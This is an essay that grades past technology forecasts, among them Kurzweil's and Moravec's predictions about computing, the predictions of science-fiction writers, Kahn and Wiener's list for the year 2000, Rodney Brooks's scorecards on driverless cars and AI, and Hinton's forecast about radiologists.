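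Kurzweil began collecting figures on technology around 1980 to help him time his own inventions. He thought most inventors fail because they release their products too early or too late, even when the products work. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) calls the pattern he found the "law of accelerating returns", under which basic measures of information technology, such as the amount of calculation a dollar buys, grow exponentially and predictably, regardless of wars or recessions.

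Kurzweil gives two reasons for exponential growth in computing. First, engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, creating a feedback loop. Second, when one kind of hardware nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, engineers have a strong incentive to find another. Each kind improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but a new one takes over in time to keep overall growth exponential. Kurzweil counts the integrated circuits of Moore's law as the fifth kind, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census.

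The law is supposed to cover only information technology. When critics joked about razors with ever more blades, Kurzweil replied that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". But he counted medicine as an information technology once biologists could read the genome, and he expected lifespans to increase as a result. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual rise would exceed a year within ten years. Luu found a rise of 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Reading DNA did get cheaper very quickly, but he had no comparable series of figures to show that people would live longer as a result.

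### Computing power equal to the brain's

Kurzweil makes a similar jump in his forecast of human-level AI, from the price of computing to what machines can do with it. The forecast rests on a threshold argument that he shares with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster computers. He expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

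Moravec estimated the brain's power from the eye. An online extract from his book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps.

1. The retina reports edges and movements from about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Doing the retina's job therefore takes $10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions a second.
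4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about $10^{14}$ instructions a second.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 200 times higher, at 20 quadrillion calculations a second. A factor of 200 delays the date by less than eight years if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, and by eleven or twelve if it doubles every eighteen months. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the brain's computing power and still get the date right to within about a decade, as long as the growth continues.

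Hardware has roughly kept to Moravec's schedule. Grace (2015) estimated that the capacity to do a billion operations a second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's trend line. In 2022 Nvidia launched a $1,599 graphics card that does about 83 trillion operations a second, close to Moravec's figure of 100 trillion. Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. In a 2001 essay quoted in *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023. By his own estimate of the brain's power, the Nvidia card provides about a four-hundredth of that per $1,000, or perhaps a fiftieth in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use.

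Both men knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power around 2020 and that the software for intelligence would follow in 2029. In an exchange of letters, Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec said that Simon, Newell and their followers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. His description fits today's language models better than almost any other from that time.

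The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computers determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. AI companies later did something close to this, though without most of the firing. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Moravec's brain-equivalent machine would have needed more than 6,000 years to perform that many. Moravec was right that computing power would drive progress, but the advances came from companies that could afford many thousands of chips at once, and nothing special happened when a cheap computer reached the power of one brain.

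### From 7% to 94%

Most assessments of Kurzweil's predictions concern one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. Graders disagree on how many predictions it contains. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 for 2009, according to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. By October Kurzweil counted 147. Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the collection of 95 AI forecasts, counted 172 for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and asked volunteers to grade them. He repeated the exercise for 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

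| Grader | Predictions | Due | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Kurzweil's "right" includes predictions he called "essentially correct", and the volunteers' includes "weakly true". The remainder are partly correct or undecided.

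Graders disagree partly because they divide up the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, then asked why a wrong prediction with an obvious qualification should count as one miss and one hit. Luu instead required every part of a prediction to be right. Luu marked "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" wrong for 2019 because both had to be in wide use, although neural networks had by then taken over speech recognition and translation.

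Luu's 7% also comes from a different list of predictions than Kurzweil's 86%. Luu used a list on Wikipedia that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86%. More than half of its items were due in 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers also found Kurzweil much less accurate for that year. Luu marked 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 with some doubtful items included. The correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse.

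Luu argues that even the volunteers' scores are too high, because Armstrong added up all their ratings although people could skip predictions. Averaging the ratings for each prediction instead makes only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 "true", or about 3%, whereas 12% of all ratings were "true". But averaging pulls every disputed prediction towards the middle of the scale, so it also cuts the "false" share from 52% to 30%. Skipping hardly mattered, since 24 of the 34 volunteers graded everything, and leaving out those who jumped around made no visible difference to the totals.

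Even a correct forecast should be judged against the technology that already existed when it was made. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and could also buy train tickets on them. Kurzweil's forecast was right, but it was less original than it seems to people who don't know about Minitel.

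Other futurists also grade their own forecasts generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rates 66% of a set of forecasts he helped make in the 1990s as "correct" and another 22% as "essentially correct", a slightly higher total than Kurzweil's.

### Essentially correct

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct. He counted a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset in a person's pockets, added the computer and printer on the desk, and expected multicore processors to push the number past twelve soon. Rennie asked how many of these devices were really networked, beyond a phone and its earpiece. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a multicore processor is still one computer. Counting only what people wear or carry gives perhaps three,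 and allowing an extra year or two wouldn't make the prediction correct.

Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, and whether he was right depends on what counts as common. He concedes that none were on sale in June of that year, but several phone apps offered spoken translation by December, and he considered them popular enough to make the prediction correct. Luu marked a similar prediction from an earlier book wrong, saying the technology was still basically hopeless in 2010. They mostly agree on the facts. The product existed by the end of 2009, but very few people were using it to hold a conversation.

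The third case is Kurzweil's prediction that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. The fastest one performed about two quadrillion. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that he was only a few years off, because IBM was building a machine of that speed. That machine began operating in 2012. Both descriptions are fair, because if speeds grow tenfold in three years, a tenfold error in speed is equivalent to a three-year error in timing.

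Kurzweil defends this tolerance with an example. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. To pass, it must convince judges in conversation that it is human. Kurzweil then made a film in which a program fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the bet in that case, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future would have been right, since his critics think his predictions are off by decades or centuries.

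He has a point about the vision, but that is a poor reason to mark a dated prediction correct, because Kurzweil started this work to get the timing right and presents the method as a guide to timing. Rennie observed that a company that had relied on Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could be in trouble.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is for 2029, three years from now. He has made it in two forms, which could easily have different outcomes. One is that a machine will pass the Turing test by then. The other, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a text hosted by the University of Southern California, is that machines will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by the same year.

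AI looks close to passing the Turing test. Language models already pass for people in short chats, although the bet sets a much stricter test. Three judges each interview the program and three people for two hours apiece, and the program has to fool at least two judges and also seem as human as most of the real people. The broader claim is less likely to come true, because a single thing that people can do and machines can't is enough to refute "everything". By December 2026, AI systems were proving important new theorems and doing programming jobs that would take a skilled person days, but they still made mistakes that few adults would make, and robots could not do most manual work.

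Kurzweil's date already looks better than most of the alternatives. Neuroscientists and AI researchers told him that his schedule was highly unrealistic. The AI experts in Walsh's 2017 survey gave a median date of 2061, even for a less demanding standard. If machines miss Kurzweil's date by five years, he will still have been far closer than that median. He was less accurate about the method. He expected researchers to reverse engineer the brain, but today's systems learned mainly from huge amounts of human writing.

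Kurzweil could score poorly on the smaller predictions and still do well on the largest one because the smaller predictions are not independent tests of his judgement. The 34 volunteers who graded the 2019 list agreed unanimously on only five predictions. They marked all five false, and all five were about convincing virtual reality, so Kurzweil lost marks repeatedly for one big mistake. One of Armstrong's readers noticed more broadly that Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but was much better on software.

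### Luu's futurists

Luu compared Kurzweil with other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, then with some people who were not on it.

| Person | What Luu graded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | A Wikipedia list | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business speaker | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
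| Bryan Caplan, economist | 23 settled bets, by Caplan's own count | 100% |

Several famous futurists are missing because Luu could not give them a meaningful score. John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, made almost no predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) was nearly as vague, though Luu says Toffler often declared a trend important just before it stopped.

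Luu admits that the comparison has a selection problem. Everyone on the Wikipedia list did badly, so Luu added Yegge, Caplan and the leaders of Microsoft from memory as examples of people who had done well. The table therefore can't show that programmers and economists predict better than futurists, since Luu could just as easily have remembered programmers who predicted badly. Luu replies that Yegge continued to be right after Luu noticed him, which is some evidence against luck, but nobody has published a count of those later predictions.

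Yegge and Caplan also made predictions in different ways. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead. Caplan, who has since done badly on a bet about AI, usually waits for somebody to make a rash claim and then bets against it. He also needed some luck to win his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, because Britain left on the last day of that month.

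Luu's grading is strict but inconsistent. Kaku wrote of 2020, "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back", and by then millions of people had a talking speaker in the kitchen. Luu marked this wrong because Kaku implied that everything would talk, but he graded some of Kurzweil's predictions by their literal wording. A more lenient grader might triple Kaku's 3% score, but Kaku would still be far behind Yegge.

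### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky's three novelists did much better than Luu's futurists. According to *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Arb Research spent about eight weeks on the project. It collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for predictions. Most of the predictions had no date. Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, and Karnofsky counted only predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

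| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Share right, counting them as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Share right, technology only | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Share right, difficult predictions only | 48% | 58% | 6% |

The last two lines, like the first set of percentages, leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Luu objects because a near miss is still a miss. Counting all of these cases as wrong is too harsh, since some really are ambiguous, so the fair figure lies between the one that leaves them out and the one that counts them all as wrong.

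Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected cars to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that time travel would still not exist.

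The results for difficult predictions are suspicious. Difficult predictions should come true less often than easy ones, and Heinlein's did, but Asimov's and Clarke's came true slightly more often. The numbers are small, so this may be chance. It may also be hindsight, because the graders knew what had happened when they rated the difficulty, and the top rating on their five-point scale was "prescient", a word people rarely use for a failed prediction. This weakens Karnofsky's case that a hit rate near 50% is respectable, because he relies on the difficulty of the predictions to make it.

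Readers disputed individual verdicts, and Arb offered $5 for every cell it changed in response. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The grader took this to mean travel for the masses and marked it wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik went up eight years later, but then found that the surrounding passage was about hospitals for old people on the Moon, which supported the grader's reading. Arb withdrew a verdict on Asimov's space cities after another reader's question, because Asimov had not given them the date Arb had assigned. The grader had also marked as correct Heinlein's forecast that one giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, apparently because autopilots exist, but changed the verdict to ambiguous after a complaint.

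Such corrections don't change the totals much, since a single verdict moves Heinlein's score by less than two percentage points. Luu's complaint is more serious because it applies to a whole class of entries. One item that Arb marked "unambiguously right" was a string of questions from Asimov about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Removing entries like that would lower the scores, though nobody has worked out by how much. Arb itself noted that almost none of the predictions included a specific level that a technology would reach by a specific year, so the novelists' 32% to 47% isn't comparable with Luu's 3% to 10%.

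### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener made predictions that were easier to grade. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) contains a numbered list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Krugman began his 1998 column with this list.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and television broadcast directly from satellites. The worst-rated included human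 hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. The experts agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite television, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that for each item, some responsible person could be found to argue that it was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, looked for a more charitable reading but found none convincing. Kahn and Wiener described the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list in the book as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put everything on the first list above 83%. If they gave each of its 100 items a 90% chance and 45 came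 true, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance.

Accuracy differed greatly between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, but no more than about half in any other field. If the fields were of similar size, roughly nine out of eleven computing forecasts were right, compared with about 40% of all the others. The economist John Kay reached much the same view without a panel in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He found that the Hudson Institute had expected too much in almost every area, including undersea colonies and mining on the ocean floor, and that electronics was the one large area where projecting the past pace of change would have predicted too little.

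Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its price falling steadily in 1967, and both trends continued. He recommends that forecasters look for other such trends. Kurzweil did this, but his forecasts were less accurate because he inferred more from the trend than Kahn and Wiener did. If computers keep getting cheaper, more businesses will buy them, and Kahn and Wiener needed to assume little more than that for their best forecasts. Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work was about the same technology and was made within a few years of theirs. Computers did get cheaper, but his forecast did not come true on time.

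## Driverless cars, radiologists and Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

In the early 2010s, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, made computers much better at recognising what is in a picture. Forecasters then predicted that computers would soon replace drivers and radiologists, whose jobs both depend on vision. Rodney Brooks thought most of the predicted dates were far too early, and in 2018 he published his own.

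### Two years, five years, next year

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told Fortune in December 2015 that he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, quotes a bolder promise from April 2019, that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that was on the road at the end of that year, and there were none.

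In October 2024 Musk said he expected to start "fully autonomous unsupervised" driving in Texas and California the next year. Brooks counted this as the eleventh year in a row that Musk had promised this for the following year. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each.

Other executives made forecasts similar to Musk's. Brooks keeps a slide of those that car and technology executives had made by March 2017, including one from Audi for full autonomy that year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of the 20 forecasts on the slide had come due and none had come true. (Brooks counted 21 forecasts in 2021 and 23 in 2022, so the total is a little unreliable.) Such forecasts are much older than deep learning. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), citing the historian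 Peter Norton, notes that General Motors promised driverless cars at the 1939 World's Fair and expected them by 1960.

Essayists soon moved from predicting driverless vehicles to predicting their effect on drivers. In May 2015 the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens published *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, in which he called the need for a basic income "imminent". In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times ran a headline that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade. That decade has now ended. The United States had about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016 and about two million in 2023. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but with only a handful of trucks. Because the headline used the word "could", it was not strictly false, but it would have been a poor reason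 to turn down a trucking job.

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, which put his deadline at 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

### Thirty-two years of homework

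*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) covers three fields: self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Most entries give a "no earlier than" (NET) date, some give a date by which Brooks expected the event (BY), and a few are marked "not in my lifetime". He promised to grade the predictions in public every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Brooks set his dates by asking how much of each technology already existed. He considered electric cars fairly easy because carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, seats, windows and nearly everything else in them. He considered the hyperloop, a proposed system for moving passengers at high speed through sealed tubes, hard because engineers would have to invent almost every part. He expected a technology to take a very long time to arrive if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and he thought even a working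 prototype would need a long time to become a product.

Brooks also expected people to be slow to adopt technologies that worked. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996. Brooks said that, by his own rules of thumb, everyone should have been using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it accounted for at most a little over 20% of any category of traffic. So he knew from the start that even his cautious method could give dates that were too early.

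In August 2026 Brooks turned this into a general account in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, software typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. In his view, forecasters go wrong when they see progress on one of these scales and assume the others will keep pace. Driverless cars fit the account well. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis in 2012. ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release, is a poor fit. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. That's a fair warning about robots and cars, which have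 to be manufactured, but chatbots have already spread faster than he says software typically does.

### The marks in 2026

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. On 26 July he graded seven more dates ahead of time. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) explains why he thought the outcomes were already certain.

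| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | What Brooks reported in 2026 | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo on course for about ten | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | NET 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people help the cars remotely | Not what was promised |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but "wildly optimistic" |
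| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Hardly any city has considered it | First date right, second in "grave danger" |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, in the laboratory | NET 2026 | No demonstration with even a single step | Right |
| The same robot on sale, then at an affordable price | NET 2030, NET 2035 | Nothing close | "In real danger" |
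| A robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right, called early |

Brooks's verdict on home robots is odd, since slow progress can't put a "no earlier than" (NET) claim in danger. He must be reading these dates as rough estimates of when the robots will arrive. Nearly all his NET dates have held as lower limits, but many were years too early as estimates.

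Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than (NET) 2027. In 2018 people told him this was absurdly gloomy, and one of his readers expected electric cars to take half the market by 2030. Their share reached 10.5% in one quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to use a tax credit before it ended, and then fell. A NET prediction can be correct and still give little idea of the actual figure, since Brooks would be as right with a share of 29% as with one of 8%. A company that had planned its factories around 30% in 2027 would have built more than three times the capacity it needed for a share of 8%.

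### Fifty-three dates

The 2018 tables contain 53 separate dates. Ten are BY dates and one is a bare "2025". The other 42, made up of 36 NET ("no earlier than") dates and six marked "not in my lifetime", can fail only if technology arrives sooner than Brooks expected. This format suited Brooks, who believed that everything takes longer than people think.

From his first scorecard, Brooks reserved pale blue for "no earlier than" (NET) predictions that had come true when what they described still hadn't appeared years later. He first used the color in 2022, for special freeway lanes where cars would drive themselves. He had assumed somebody would build such lanes, but nobody tried, and he asked whether he really deserved credit for predicting that they wouldn't exist yet.

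The BY dates are a better test, and eight of the ten are settled.

- Two were about spaceflight and came true. A private company flew people to the edge of space in 2018, and an American rocket put astronauts in orbit in 2020.
- Two more were about spaceflight and failed. A second American company did not put people in orbit by 2022, and tourists are not making more than one suborbital flight a week in 2026.
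- One was about academics noticing the limits of deep learning "by 2017". Brooks posted it on 1 January 2018, so it wasn't a prediction.
- Two were about the press. Technical magazines did report limits of deep learning in 2018. The popular press was supposed to carry stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and Brooks marked this right because The Economist and others had accepted that it was oversold, which is a much weaker claim.
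- The last was about the "next big thing" in AI, and his mark for it is disputed.

That leaves two clear successes, two clear failures and a few predictions that count as correct only if judged leniently. Eight cases are far too few to call him a poor forecaster, but they don't support the claim that his predictions "held up pretty well" either.

Brooks's "no earlier than" (NET) predictions deserve more credit when they contradicted people who were confident. In 2018 carmakers with billions of dollars at stake were promising full autonomy by 2021, and Brooks was right to tell readers not to believe them. He deserves little credit for predicting that flying cars would not reach 0.1% of American cars before 2050.

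Brooks is the only one who grades his predictions. His original post dates the first driverless taxi service to no earlier than (NET) 2022, but every scorecard from 2022 onwards gives NET 2021, although he says he has never changed that column. This is probably a copying error that an outside grader would have caught, and both dates hold under his strict definition of "driverless".

Brooks also doesn't score the predictions he makes in passing. In January 2021 he wrote that its ramblings would keep GPT-3, an early large language model, out of "any serious product". By the middle of 2022, programmers were paying for an assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. This prediction was a bigger mistake than any he has marked against himself. He readily admits when he was too optimistic, which is easy for a sceptic, but by early 2021 he had admitted to being too pessimistic only once, about how soon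 investors would see through the hype.

Brooks's five new predictions, for the decade to 2036, will be harder to grade than his old ones. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

### What counts as driverless

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat since 2023, and it opened the service to everyone in the city in June 2024. Brooks had predicted that no such taxi service would exist before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that it "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years early. He created a new category for it, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking the prediction wrong. The category covers things that seem to have happened but aren't what companies promised.

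Brooks objects to calling the cars driverless when people help run them. Waymo has staff who look at a car's camera images and tell it, for example, to ignore a broken signal or go around a parked lorry. Through an app called Honk, it also pays gig workers around $20 to do things like shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks also makes an economic point. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because no company would have to pay a person to attend to each ride.

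A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that Waymo's driverless cars sometimes rely on remote staff. The cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

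Brooks had largely stated his objection to remote help before the cars could prove him wrong. His 2018 table doesn't mention it, but in January 2019, almost two years before Waymo opened its first service without drivers to the public, he wrote that driverless meant no human in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo arguably meets that condition, because by his own account the remote staff advise the car but don't steer or brake. He believes they give advice every few miles. Waymo doesn't publish a figure, and Brooks has never said how rare the help would have to be before he would call a car driverless.

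Brooks has two better defences, both based on his original post. First, the entry required "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off, and Waymo still chooses where to stop. In August 2026 a car left him somewhere other than his house after more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. Second, he said his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" rather than demonstrations.

Waymo's business is growing. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. That month's total is more than a third of the four million rides Waymo gave everywhere in 2024. But the cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive, which is expensive, and ride counts don't show whether Waymo makes money.

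A neutral grader would probably still mark NET 2032 as wrong, because hundreds of thousands of people a week use these cars as taxis and an awkward drop-off half a block away is a minor defect. Brooks is also inconsistent. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help towards his 50-city prediction, because the world had "changed out from under" him. He was going to be right about that one anyway. Applying the same rule to the 2032 prediction would make it wrong, but he has not done so.

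His conclusion about the 50 cities looks safe, though his arithmetic is out of date. He argued that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to multiply that number by five in 2027 to reach 50. By 2 September it was already in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It would now have to multiply by about three and a half in 2027, which is still very unlikely. Waymo has also grown quickly within its existing areas. In late October it expanded in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It has had setbacks too, and in May it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

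The robotaxi fleet is still small. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates totaling at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 of them around San Francisco. Musk predicted a million for 2020, more than 250 times as many. Robotaxis arrived several years later than Musk's dates and about eight years before Brooks's.

### The next big thing

Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it by 2018. In January 2024 he marked this prediction correct, naming large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as the next big thing. They became famous in the period he predicted, and they are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017.

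Large language models are a form of deep learning. A transformer is a deep neural network, trained by the same basic method as the image-recognition networks of 2012. In January 2022 Brooks reviewed the candidates, including transformers, and complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". Nothing else did come along, but he still gave himself a good grade.

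Brooks has some grounds for his favourable grade. When a reader called Yann objected in January 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, Brooks answered that he hadn't meant it would. He meant that the hype would move to a new "poster child", which students applying to graduate school would mention more often than deep learning. Language models easily meet that test, which he set before anyone knew the result. So he was right about what would become fashionable, but wrong if "beyond deep learning" meant a different technique, as he himself understood it in 2022. He admits that he had no idea the new thing would be language models. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) repeated his favourable grade to a much larger audience, along with his warning that another AI winter might come soon.

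### Why hospitals kept hiring radiologists

Driverless cars came late because driving was harder than the forecasters thought. In radiology, programs could read some scans very well within five years of Hinton's prediction, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that deep learning had not become better than radiologists in five years "and it isn't now", which is too sweeping. In January 2020 researchers at Google reported in Nature that their system had beaten all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. But the test used only stored images of one kind, while radiologists read many kinds of scan and look for hundreds of conditions. Brooks is also right that radiologists can reason about the causes of something they have never seen before.

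The best evidence from real patients is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, guided by the program's marks. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and AI did not increase false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

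The results are impressive, but they don't show that the program is better than a radiologist, because a radiologist read every image in both groups. The program replaced most of the second readings. If hospitals had a fixed number of scans and radiologists did nothing but read them, a 44% cut would have put many radiologists out of work.

There are too few radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. The Royal College of Radiologists put Britain's shortage at 29% in 2024.

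Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which explains much of this. A study of three Vancouver hospitals, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, carrying out procedures and teaching. If AI cut the work of reading every kind of scan by 44%, as it did for mammograms in Sweden, it would save about 16% of a radiologist's working time (44% of 36%). If the work grew by 4% a year, as populations aged and doctors ordered more scans, the growth would use up that saving in four to five years. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different countries and different kinds of work, but it shows how a hospital could have a very useful tool and still be short of staff.

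Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable account of what the programs can do. They matched or beat specialists at some kinds of image by his first deadline, though they still can't do all of a radiologist's reading at his second. But the replacement of radiologists did not happen at all by either date, and his advice to stop training them depended on it. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the first missing class would have been the one due to qualify in 2021, when Hinton expected nobody to need them.

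## Predictions that AI would stall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus began his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), with Hinton's advice about radiologists. He pointed out that AI had not yet replaced a single radiologist, then wrongly argued that deep learning might be running out of room to improve.

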